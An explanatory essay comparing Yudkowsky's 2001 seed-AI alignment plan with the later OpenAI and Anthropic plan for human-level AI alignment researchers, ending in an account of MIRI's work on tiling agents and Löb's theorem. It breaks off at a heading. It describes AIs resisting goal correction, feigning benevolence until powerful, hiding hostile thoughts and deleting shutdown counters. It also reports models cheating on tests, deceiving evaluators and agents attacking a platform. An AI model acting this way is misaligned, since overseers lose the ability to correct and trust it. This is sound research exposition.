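# From aligning a self-improving seed AI to aligning human-level AI research assistants

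## Two answers to the question of which AI to align

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, though researchers differ over whether "people" means the system's developers or humanity as a whole. The people who began work on the problem around 2001 planned to align a single program, which they expected to improve itself until it far surpassed any human mind. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now have the nearer-term goal of building a system that is roughly as good as a human researcher and trustworthy enough to help align the more capable systems that follow it.

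Both groups hope that AI far beyond human ability will benefit people. They disagree about which system humans must align on their own, before any AI can take over part of the work.

### What alignment covers

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone gives it, which includes working out what the person meant. Value alignment concerns whether the AI holds general principles and acts on them when its instructions conflict or in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. A goal-aligned assistant will not book a ticket with two nights in an airport, because it can guess that the traveller would not want that. A value-aligned assistant will also refuse to pay with a stranger's card number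 that it finds online, even though the traveller never mentioned cards. Pachocki grants that the distinction is not sharp, since an AI that cares about someone's goals has to infer the values behind them.

### How one machine could lead to a smarter one

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at practically every mental task. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason for expecting one, in a passage that the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention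 people would ever need to make.

This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. An AI improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement helps to make the next. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) stresses that the system must become better at improving itself. A program that engineers a faster kind of memory meets this definition, but one that buys more memory does not, because it only runs faster. Yampolskiy also distinguishes direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes every change itself, from indirect recursive self-improvement, in which people and AI work together.

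Good was certain the intelligence explosion would happen, but later writers questioned it because each round of improvement might yield less than the one before. Yudkowsky described the possibilities using the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. For AI, *k* would measure how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

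For example, *k* is below one when a system that puts an amount of work *w* into its own design gains only the natural logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the first gain is about 6.908. When the system adds that gain to its effort, the next gain is about 6.915, and later gains hardly change. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". With *k* slightly above one, AI adds to growth much as new inventions have long added to the world economy. Good's explosion needs a *k* well above one.

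The pace also depends on how long each round takes. When Enrico Fermi's team set off the first human-made self-sustaining reaction in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, which left the team time to shut the pile down. The level rose this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. Without those delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Yudkowsky offered the pile as an illustration and warned against arguing from it. Nobody knew the corresponding number for AI.

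### A written program and a trained model

The two plans start from different kinds of AI. A seed AI is a program that people design from the start to understand and rewrite itself until it becomes superintelligent. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for alignment and related subjects, describes a program that begins with minimal intelligence and repeatedly rewrites its own source code until it reaches or passes human level.

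Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. To train a language model, an automatic procedure gives the network some text, measures how far its prediction of the next word is from the real one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this on an enormous scale. No one writes the resulting skills by hand or can simply read them off the weights. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and compares studying it to neuroscience, where researchers can explain small mechanisms but can't fully describe the whole. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on alignment, expected self-improvement to be harder for neural networks than for a seed AI, because nobody had built neural networks for that purpose.

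After this first stage, a language model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on human feedback. The model writes several answers to a request, and people mark which they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences and scores each new answer, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to Pachocki, AI systems now do most of the grading, by comparing a model's behaviour with a written statement of how it should act.

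Training of this kind works well on average but can fail in unfamiliar situations. Pachocki's example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere.

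Human feedback is also limited because the people giving it must understand in detail what the system did. In 2023, Jan Leike, then co-leader of an OpenAI team on aligning superintelligence, explained this problem to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. If a system did the work of millions of researchers, nobody could inspect it all, and people would miss important errors. Leike and others hope to extend human judgement with scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI helps people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone.

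A successor model is the next, more capable system, which the current model helps to build, train or check. The current model can do this without altering itself, for example by writing code or running experiments for the training of a separate model. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the most capable models were already helping to develop their successors by April 2026.

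### The plan of 2001: one program, started once

Yudkowsky set out the first plan while at a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a team that designs the goals of one seed AI and the machinery it will use to keep learning what is good for people. He called a system Friendly AI if it benefits humans and does not harm them, however far it advances. The team starts the program, and it begins to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky told designers to assume that it could reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, and that no human could step in while it changed. AI of about human ability would then exist "very briefly, if at all". Soon afterwards the team can no longer reliably correct the program, which is assumed to have technology that people lack. The first version therefore has to pass human level without an unrecoverable error.

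Yudkowsky compared these assumptions to those of a bridge engineer, who plans for ten times the expected traffic and assumes most of it will be fifteen-ton trucks. He also thought a single, very fast takeoff was the most likely scenario.

The programmers were almost certain to make some mistakes, so the plan called for an AI that could recognise and repair them. Yudkowsky also proposed "controlled ascent", a feature that even a primitive self-improving program could include, which would save the program and halt it if its improvement suddenly sped up.

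### The later plan: one model helps align the next

In the second plan, a company trains a model roughly as good as its own staff at alignment research. AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and Leike expected to hand over the work one kind of task at a time. Before relying on the model, the staff check whether it would lie to them or try to seize control, and whether it could copy its own weights to a computer outside the company. If the results satisfy them, they put it to work on alignment research.

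Leike told Filan that this first system should start by working out how to "better align the next iteration of itself". He did not expect it to solve the alignment of superintelligence. Each system, more capable than the last, would do the same for its successor until one found a way to align a superintelligence. Leike said he could not yet describe the methods it would use.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, restated the plan in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argued that people need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, and that they do not need to align superintelligence directly. They can check such a model because alignment research is their own field, and they can still read and understand its work.

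Leike's account also shows how the plan treats mistakes. Some models from early 2025 cheated on programming tests or deceived people in evaluations, and early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates. Anthropic removed most of that deception before release, and its models from later in 2025 behaved much better on its main test, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Leike calls the test very imperfect. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic let Claude look for fixes itself, and Claude found them for all ten alignment failures the researchers had chosen.

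### Four questions that separate the plans

| | Seed AI (2001) | Human-level researcher (2023 onwards) |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the first system to align? | Below human level at the start, superintelligent perhaps weeks or hours later, with the same values throughout | About as good as human experts at alignment research, uneven elsewhere |
| What must it want? | The good of humanity, in situations its designers never imagined and with almost unlimited power | To do the research honestly, without deceiving its developers or escaping from them |
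| Who does the remaining alignment work? | The AI itself, which completes and corrects its own values | The AI and its human checkers, who align the next system together |
| How many mistakes can people survive? | None that the AI cannot repair | Several, if people catch them in one model and fix them before or in the next |

The demands in the second row differ so much because the first plan ends with one AI that potentially has nearly absolute physical power over the world, so Yudkowsky required it to handle any moral question that a human could answer. A model that does research for a company can leave most such questions to people, but it must not mislead those who read its results. That is the minimum for the second plan, and some who follow it want more. Pachocki, whose company intends to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, mostly means value alignment when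 he speaks of the long-term problem, including honesty, integrity and love for humanity.

On the third question, the plans are more alike than they first appear, because both leave much of the problem to an AI. Under the first plan, people may already be unable to check the AI that finishes the work, while under the second they hand over the work when they can still follow it. They then have to build each later system's trustworthiness on that of the one before.

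Both plans involve recursive self-improvement. The seed AI improves itself directly, in Yampolskiy's sense. The later plan relies on the indirect kind, in which people and models together produce the next model, and Leike wrote in January 2026 that this process had begun. Each round has also taken longer than a program would take to rewrite its own code. In 2023, Leike estimated that a large training run took a few months. But he warns that as AI takes over more of the research, capabilities might rise so quickly that little time remains to work out how to align a superintelligence. The "several" mistakes in the last row also include only those that people notice.

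A third target, the task AGI, came between these two. It is a general AI that carries out limited orders from humans and then stops. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a genie. A task AGI's designers would not have to decide in advance everything that is good for humanity, because people would choose each task. However, it would work out in the world, whereas the first system in the later plan mainly does research.

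## The seed AI, and why its values had to be right in advance

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes its original goal in 2000 as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its founders, including Yudkowsky, assumed that an AI more intelligent than people would also be more moral. If they had been right, nobody would have needed to give a seed AI good values, because it would have found them as it became more intelligent.

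Yudkowsky dropped the assumption that good values come with intelligence when he began to study the problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled his blunder at sixteen of thinking he only had to build a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". The institute turned to alignment around 2003, but he had already set out the problem in *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. If good values do not come with intelligence, people have to put them in, and he argued that they would have to do so before the program took off.

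### Planning for a harder case

Yudkowsky told designers to prepare for a more dangerous AI than a cautious forecaster would predict. One reason was that an AI that stays Friendly when it has advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, will probably stay Friendly when it runs a city's traffic system, but an AI that is safe with traffic may not be safe with nanotechnology. The other reason was the difference in stakes. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of an AI that decides the future of billions should weigh as much as the certainty of a traffic system that holds a few million lives. Yudkowsky did not take the arithmetic literally, but he agreed that higher stakes can justify preparing for a less likely AI.

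The table pairs the assumptions he warned against with the ones he wanted designers to make, and adds his own expectations.

| Do not count on | Plan for | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|---|
| Months or years before the AI passes human level | Weeks or hours until superintelligence | A very fast takeoff |
| Slow self-improvement that needs human help | Fast redesign by the AI alone, without human input | The same, for a seed AI |
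| An AI that must cooperate with people to survive | An AI with its own nanotechnology and no need to bargain | Nearly absolute physical power, at least potentially |
| An AI that lacks the skill to rewrite its goals or resist changes to them | An AI that understands its goals and can change them at will | The same, for a seed AI |
| A chance to pull the plug on the first version | No unrecoverable error in the first version | The same, once takeoff begins |
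| Thoughts that people can observe | Hostile thoughts that the AI could probably hide | Listed as a precaution |
| A single AI | Many AIs, any one of which could severely damage humanity | A single AI |
| Reliable hardware | Faulty hardware and buggy software | Ordinary multiprocessor machines, at least at first |

The assumptions that Yudkowsky's argument depends on were therefore predictions as well as precautions. The faulty hardware and the crowd of rival AIs were only safety margins. Showing that a danger is unlikely does not refute a safety margin, but a margin can be excessive if it rules out a method that would have worked. He saw that caution has a limit, because if the program that took off was stupid enough, he was not sure that any amount of programming could give it lasting values.

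His strictest rule was that Friendly AI could not use "solutions which rely on the AI having limited intelligence", or on its believing something false. He granted that these might work very well for a while, but he expected them to fail completely in the long term. He also told designers to assume that nobody could contain an AI by force. He wrote that an unFriendly AI above human level would probably mean the loss of humanity, even if its makers locked it in a basement with only a text terminal and no internet connection.

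The later plan depends on what this rule forbids, since people can check the first model only while it stays near their own level. Leike agrees that such checks stop working on a much more capable system, but they only have to last until the model has helped to find a way of checking its successor. Whether that is reasonable depends on how long AI stays near human level. A temporary check would be almost useless if an AI passed through that stage in an afternoon, but people could get a great deal of work out of it if the stage lasted for years.

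### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky did not lay out his case as a numbered argument, but it has this shape:

1. A self-improving AI goes from below human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours.
2. It controls its own redesign, including the redesign of its goals.
3. From then on, people can no longer correct it.
4. Few of the goals an AI could have are good for humans.
5. So the AI must have the right values before it starts.

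The institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave a short defence of the fast takeoff. It granted that the easiest improvements come first, but still predicted rapid progress because hardware might be plentiful by the time someone wrote the right software, so that many copies of the AI could run at high speed. It also pointed out that humans are the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could, which suggests that much greater intelligence is possible. These are reasons to expect acceleration, but they fit a takeoff of several years as well as one of several hours. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued at length in 2008 over roughly this question of speed.

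A seed AI controls its own redesign by definition, so the premise amounts to assuming that a seed AI would arrive before any other powerful kind of AI. Yudkowsky did consider "self-opaque neural nets", networks that can't see how they work and so lack the skill to rewrite their goals, but he listed them among the comforts that designers should not count on. Today's language models are much closer to that description than to a seed AI. They help build their successors, but developers still run the training and can examine the new model before deploying it.

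People could lose the ability to correct an AI either because it changes too fast or because it resists correction. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI making a million changes to its own code, one after another, none of which could be allowed to go catastrophically wrong. Yudkowsky explained resistance with an example in which a programmer wants to delete one of an AI's three goals. If the AI permits this, its future self will work towards only two of its present goals instead of all three. The AI judges both futures by the goals it has now, so it refuses.

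An AI might give in to threats, but Yudkowsky noted that it would do better to cheat if it thought it could get away with it. The 2010 paper warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because it cannot pursue its goals if people destroy it. Such deception does not require a fast takeoff. A slow takeoff gives people more chances to notice a problem, but an AI that hides its aims will reduce those chances.

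On the fourth premise, Yudkowsky and colleagues described the danger as indifference, not the resentment that AIs in films develop toward their makers. Humans need resources to survive, and a superintelligence that could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy might have other uses for those resources. Yudkowsky had earlier given examples of harmless-sounding goals that go wrong. An AI that learns to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. One that works for presses of a reward button might fill the same space with ever larger records of its total reward.

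Developers do not pick a goal at random, so even if most possible goals are bad, the argument also depends on the claim that their best efforts would usually fail to produce a good one. The smiley-face example illustrates that claim but does not prove it.

The programmers had to get right in advance whatever would make the AI look for their mistakes and repair them. In this conclusion, "the right values" cannot mean a complete and correct account of what is good, because the plan already allowed for those mistakes.

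### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the work into the problems of Friendliness content, acquisition and structure. Content is what an AI needs to make a particular decision correctly, such as whether to give a frightened patient bad news. Acquisition is the AI's ability to learn such content from what people say and do. Structure is the reason the AI tries to learn it.

He suspected that acquisition was the hardest of these in absolute terms. But building an AI smart enough to be dangerous requires solving the general problem of learning, so acquisition would largely come with intelligence. The wish to use that intelligence to learn what is good for people would not, so structure was the part specific to Friendly AI. He thought that with an excellent structure, the programmers might in theory need no account of what is good. They could answer the AI's questions about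 real and imaginary decisions, explain their reasons, and let it generalise.

He used respect for what individuals want as a working model of what the AI should value. The AI should not cause pain, death or change that someone has not agreed to, and it should try to fulfil people's requests. A finished Friendly AI would give its programmers no special treatment, and would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from a stranger. The later plan gives developers a much larger role, since they must be able to correct the model or shut it down.

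A story about a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy shows why the structure of an AI's goals matters. In the first version, an AI with fixed goals decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he protests, it refuses to change its goal because doing so would make the copies less likely. In the second, he gives it the overriding goal of making him satisfied with its goals, and it proposes to rewire his brain. In the third, the AI treats his words as evidence of what a sane version of him would want. It accepts his correction, but it has already converted the American Midwest during the conversation. Only an AI that also remembers its earlier mistakes, and sees that a ten-second delay does little harm, thinks to ask him before it acts.

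The main fix is to make the AI treat its current goals as guesses that approximate something outside itself. Yudkowsky called this external reference semantics. If a programmer deletes a goal, the deletion gives the AI information about what its goals are meant to approximate, so the AI has a reason to take it into account.

In his worked example, an AI is considering an action that it thinks has a 90% chance of being Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible situations, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmer says so in 72,000 of those. The action is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and the programmer mistakenly calls it Friendly in 100 of those. If the AI hears "Friendly", the probability rises to 72,000 out of 72,100, or 99.86%. Hearing "unFriendly" reverses the AI's belief, leaving it 99.90% sure that the action is unFriendly. Silence raises the probability of Friendliness slightly,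 to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad things than on good ones.

Yudkowsky did not think this was enough. If the system merely raises or lowers a number whenever it receives a signal, the AI will end up pursuing the signal, even if the number is called a probability. The reasoning is also circular, because the AI trusts its programmers because of a statement they typed in. He called this circularity real and irreducible, but not fatal.

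The AI therefore has to learn why the programmers say what they say. Yudkowsky suggested starting with typing errors. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, and the AI learns that what she typed can differ from what she meant. Later it learns to spot decisions she based on a false belief, and then faults in her reasoning. Eventually it should be able to recognise that its own design, including how it handles goals, might contain her mistakes. He called this last ability causal validity semantics, and wanted it in place before the AI could take off.

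Once an AI is Friendly, its resistance to unwelcome changes becomes useful. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared such an AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI that wants to be Friendly, and can predict what a change to its code will do, should reject changes that would make it unfriendly. Later work treated guaranteeing this through a long series of rewrites as a problem of mathematical proof.

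Yudkowsky proposed testing the AI before launch with "wisdom tournaments", in which the team would give a copy of the AI false information, insert bugs in its code or switch off half its mind, and see whether it still made good decisions. The team would learn a good deal about an AI that was trying to be good but much less about one that was imitating benevolence, and the tests could not show how either would behave at a level of intelligence it had not yet reached.

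### Controlled ascent

An AI that welcomes correction can still improve too fast for anyone to correct it. Yudkowsky pointed out that a takeoff begins when a program has enough computing power and skill at rewriting its code, regardless of how much its programmers have taught it about Friendliness. He saw a warning in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb. When Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that a takeoff happened to be impossible. By contrast, physicists on the Manhattan Project had calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and reportedly put the chance at three in a million.

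Controlled ascent relies on a counter. Suppose a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, and a programmer approves them each evening. If 50,000 unapproved improvements accumulate, the program stops improving itself and calls the team. If the unapproved total still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. For an AI that understands itself a little, these two steps would be goals of its own, and Yudkowsky added a hidden emergency shutdown at 51,050. The program updates and checks the count at every improvement, because a lot could happen in an hour.

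He called the simple version makeshift. It counts improvements without judging how large they are, and it would miss an AI that reached general intelligence within the first 50,000. A young AI might delete the counter, thinking it was a bug. A more mature one would notice that somebody had switched it off for eight hours and would wonder whether that was good.

Past that point the AI has to agree to the pause, so the programmers must give it a reason. They teach it that self-improvement is good because it leads to future Friendliness, and that too much of it without human guidance may lead to the opposite. The AI then slows down because it now judges further improvement undesirable. Yudkowsky thought this could justify a temporary delay but probably not a permanent one. It would also stop working once the AI could predict everything its programmers might say, since it would then learn nothing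 new from their answers. After that, he relied on a Friendly AI to do what they would, for good reasons, have told it to do.

Controlled ascent is the part of the 2001 plan closest to the later one, because people use a pause at an intermediate level to catch up. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI in the middle of a takeoff might help an unprepared company finish the work, though he doubted there would be time. He did not want to depend on such a pause, and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during one.

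### Handing over the question of what is good

By 2004 Yudkowsky wanted to remove the programmers' moral opinions from the starting point as far as he could. His new proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would have the AI work out and act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought more quickly, were closer to who they wish they were, and had spent longer maturing together.

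In his simplest example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked but would not help him. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. An AI could follow the wishes Fred would have if he were more like the person he wants to be, and those would not include the murder.

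Such predictions can go wrong, so Yudkowsky named three measures of how far to trust them. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the extrapolated wishes were too chaotic overall, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

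Within two days of writing these rules about agreement, Yudkowsky made them optional, because they made it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design. CEV is only meant to be the procedure that the AI starts with. The AI uses it to work out what procedure humanity would prefer, which could be quite different. So the programmers "do not need to get the dynamic exactly right the first time", though their version must work well enough to answer very complex questions.

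He rejected the more liberal-sounding idea of giving each person their own wish, because it could not be undone. Humanity as a whole could decide to let individuals go their own way, but separate individuals could not change the rules that divided them.

Yudkowsky also considered a check before launch, which he called a Last Judge. The programmers would choose a broad-minded person to look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But a good future might horrify any judge from the present. In 1800, he wrote, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of America in 2000. He left the matter open, but his rule was that nobody should trust a system until it works better than they do, including at checking whether a Friendly AI works.

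CEV addressed only one of the three things that Yudkowsky said Friendly AI requires. The AI must keep a precisely specified aim while it rewrites itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. Someone must choose a good aim, and CEV was his answer to that. Designers also need a way of specifying aims that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He called this last requirement "the hard part", and the smiley faces were his example of failing at it.

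A team could therefore agree completely on CEV and still build an AI that pursues something else. Under CEV, the AI works out what is good, but people still have to make an AI that cares about the answer, and they have to do so before the AI can help. Yudkowsky wrote that without a technical solution, it does not matter what the designers want.

### Could the first AI be a tool?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the institute. He agreed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but he thought the institute's plan would increase the danger.

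He supposed that the institute had built a superintelligence with a formal argument for its Friendliness, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the result, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers with decades of practice still find that a security proof is wrong or proves the wrong thing. A flaw in the AI's picture of the world could also stay hidden until the AI had already made large changes.

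His alternative was to separate tools from agents. Google Maps scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver to decide. An agent would compute the best route and then drive it. Karnofsky argued that programmers could usually make even a very intelligent system display its best plan instead of carrying it out. Since such a tool would not be trying to maximise anything in the world, it would have no reason to deceive its users. Programmers could even let one improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, leaving them with a new tool.

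The most important use he suggested was in alignment. A tool with general intelligence might help people think through Friendliness so well that all earlier theory would become pointless. People could also use it to safely test any goals they meant to give an agent later. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's division of goals into Friendly and unFriendly would turn out to be irrelevant, because people knew so little about how AI would develop. In one future he described, weaker AI tools would change the world so much before general AI arrived that any earlier theory would be useless.

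In his reply later that year, Yudkowsky conceded that a planning system that does not modify itself might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that it would be simple. No program can examine every possible plan, so something in it has to select which plans to consider. If the program also has to explain its choice, someone must specify what counts as a good explanation. A program that scores itself on the accuracy of its predictions might truthfully tell a sick man that he will soon die whatever he does, and count the disease as gone when he kills himself. A program that scores itself on how good the result looks to people might mislead them about how the result would be achieved. And a user who is told that a certain DNA sequence produces a cure for cancer may have no way to check.

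He also doubted that people would keep AI as just a tool. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs place their own orders, because asking a person each time is impractical. He pointed out that most software acts directly instead of making suggestions to a person. He turned out to be right. Companies now sell language models that both answer questions and act as agents.

Yudkowsky questioned the 90% estimate, asking how anyone could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but the brain that produces them is finite. He added that a proof of stable goals would not guarantee safety, since most of the work is choosing the right thing to prove. Karnofsky admitted that he had given no tight argument for his figure, but his complaint about feedback did not depend on it. Wisdom tournaments would have provided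 some feedback, but only from an AI less capable than the one the team was about to release.

They disagreed most sharply over whether an AI could do the philosophical part of the work. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could correctly tell people what AI to build would be as hard to make as Friendly AI itself. He could not see how to write a program that would knowably solve a deep puzzle its programmers had not already solved. Leike and others who want AI to do alignment research instead train a model on a great deal of human work and then try to judge what it produces, so they need to be able to recognise a good answer.

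## Stable self-improvement as a problem of proof

Gandhi can refuse the pill because he knows what it would do to him. A seed AI has to judge changes that would make it more intelligent, and it cannot work out in advance everything the new version will do. From about 2012, Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers turned this into the mathematical question of when an agent can have good reason to trust a successor that it builds but cannot fully predict.

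### Trust without prediction

A programmer who writes a strong chess program cannot predict its exact moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. She can still expect it to win, because she knows how it chooses its moves. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI applied the same point to self-improving agents in a report on "Vingean reflection", which they named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises their argument that an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are.

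The usual model of a rational agent, the expected utility maximiser, doesn't cover building a successor whose actions the agent can't predict. An expected utility maximiser gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, weights each score by the outcome's probability and chooses the action with the highest total. To score the action "build this successor", it would have to work out what the successor will do in each situation, and if it could do that, it would have little need for the successor.

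Fallenstein and Soares therefore studied agents that use formal proofs. A proof can cover cases nobody has examined, as the proof of Pythagoras's theorem covers triangles nobody has drawn. They doubted that real agents would rely on proofs alone, but they thought proof was the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had opened this line of work with a draft paper, which Yudkowsky announced in June 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They wanted an agent that would approve building another agent much like itself, with similar goals, which would approve another in turn. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

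### An agent that acts only on proof

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a compact version of the problem. Its agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester, which is clever but not fully trusted, proposes an action along with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The verifier, which is simple, checks the proof line by line. If it finds a mistake, the agent takes the default action.

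Checking can be this mechanical because every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The axioms and rules together make up a proof system, which we can call *T*. One common choice is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for almost all ordinary mathematics.

Anyone who believes that *T* proves only true things can see that this agent never does worse than its default. Now suppose that it considers building a successor with the same design. It needs to reach the same conclusion about the successor, and it has to do so inside *T*:

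1. The successor will either take the default action or take an action that *T* proves to be at least as good.
2. If it takes the default action, it does no worse than the default.
3. If it takes another action, *T* proves that this action is at least as good. The parent cannot check the proof, because it does not know which action the successor will choose.
4. So the parent needs a general principle: whatever *T* proves is true.

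The difficulty is in the last step. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to the tiling paper, the mathematician Nik Weaver pointed out that approving one action of a second agent only requires accepting one of its judgements, while handing over decisions to that agent requires vouching for every judgement it might make.

### Why no consistent system can vouch for itself

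The principle in step 4 applies to every statement, including the false statement 0 = 1. In that case it becomes "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this is equivalent to "*T* does not prove that 0 = 1", so *T* would be proving its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 rules this out for any consistent system that can do ordinary arithmetic.

Perhaps *T* could still vouch for itself on the statements that matter to the agent. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it cannot do so usefully. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* already proves *P*. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

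- Suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true".
- Add the axiom "*P* is false" to *T*, and call the larger system *T\**.
- *T\** proves that *T* does not prove *P*, because otherwise *P* would be true.
- If *T* does not prove *P*, then adding "*P* is false" to it causes no contradiction. So *T\** proves its own consistency.
- By Gödel's theorem, *T\** is therefore inconsistent. The assumption that *P* is false leads to a contradiction, so *T* proves *P*.

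If the agent's designers add the general principle to *T*, then *T* proves that every action is at least as good as the default in every situation, and the verifier will accept any action. If they use a system that mathematicians trust, such as ZFC, the principle is missing and the agent cannot justify a successor of its own kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. It also stops the agent from justifying a decision to leave its own code unchanged, because the model treats the agent's future self as another successor.

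The obstacle also affects an earlier design, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares showed that such a machine cannot verify a successor that uses the same proof system. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite would be better than staying as it is, because it cannot rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the unchanged machine might happen to find a proof that leads it to a perfect plan, and no rewrite is certain to do better than that.

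### Three generations

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its maker's. Let *T0* be ZFC. *T1* adds to *T0* the principle that whatever *T0* proves is true, and *T2* adds to *T1* the same principle about *T1*.

| Agent | Proof system | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | *T2* | Agents that use *T1* or *T0* |
| Second | *T1* | Agents that use *T0* |
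| Third | *T0* | None that use *T0* |

Suppose these agents run a reservoir and may open or close a gate only if they can prove the water will stay below the top of the dam. The first agent cannot predict next spring's floods or how the second agent will respond. But it knows that the second agent will move a gate only when *T1* proves the move safe, and it has an axiom that whatever *T1* proves is true. It therefore concludes that the second agent will keep the water below the top of the dam, and builds that agent. The second agent builds the third by the same reasoning, with *T0* in place of *T1*.

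The third agent can still run the reservoir, since it can prove that particular moves are safe. But to approve a faster version of itself that also uses *T0*, it would need to prove in *T0* that whatever *T0* proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it cannot. It therefore has to reject an improvement that any engineer would accept.

An agent that starts with *T7* can rewrite itself seven times. Its designers could start it with *T1,000,000* instead, but the number of rewrites would still be fixed in advance. Each version would also be able to prove less than the one that built it, even though self-improvement is supposed to produce smarter agents.

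### What happens when an agent trusts too easily

An agent that trusts its successors too much can fail just as badly. In an example that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or prove that it will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

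An agent that uses ZFC presses the button, because it cannot trust its later self enough to justify waiting. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects the agent here, and any remedy for the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. The paradox can also arise without formal proof. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others had designed a system that reasons with probabilities to avoid the obstacle, and it failed in almost the same way.

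### Partial remedies

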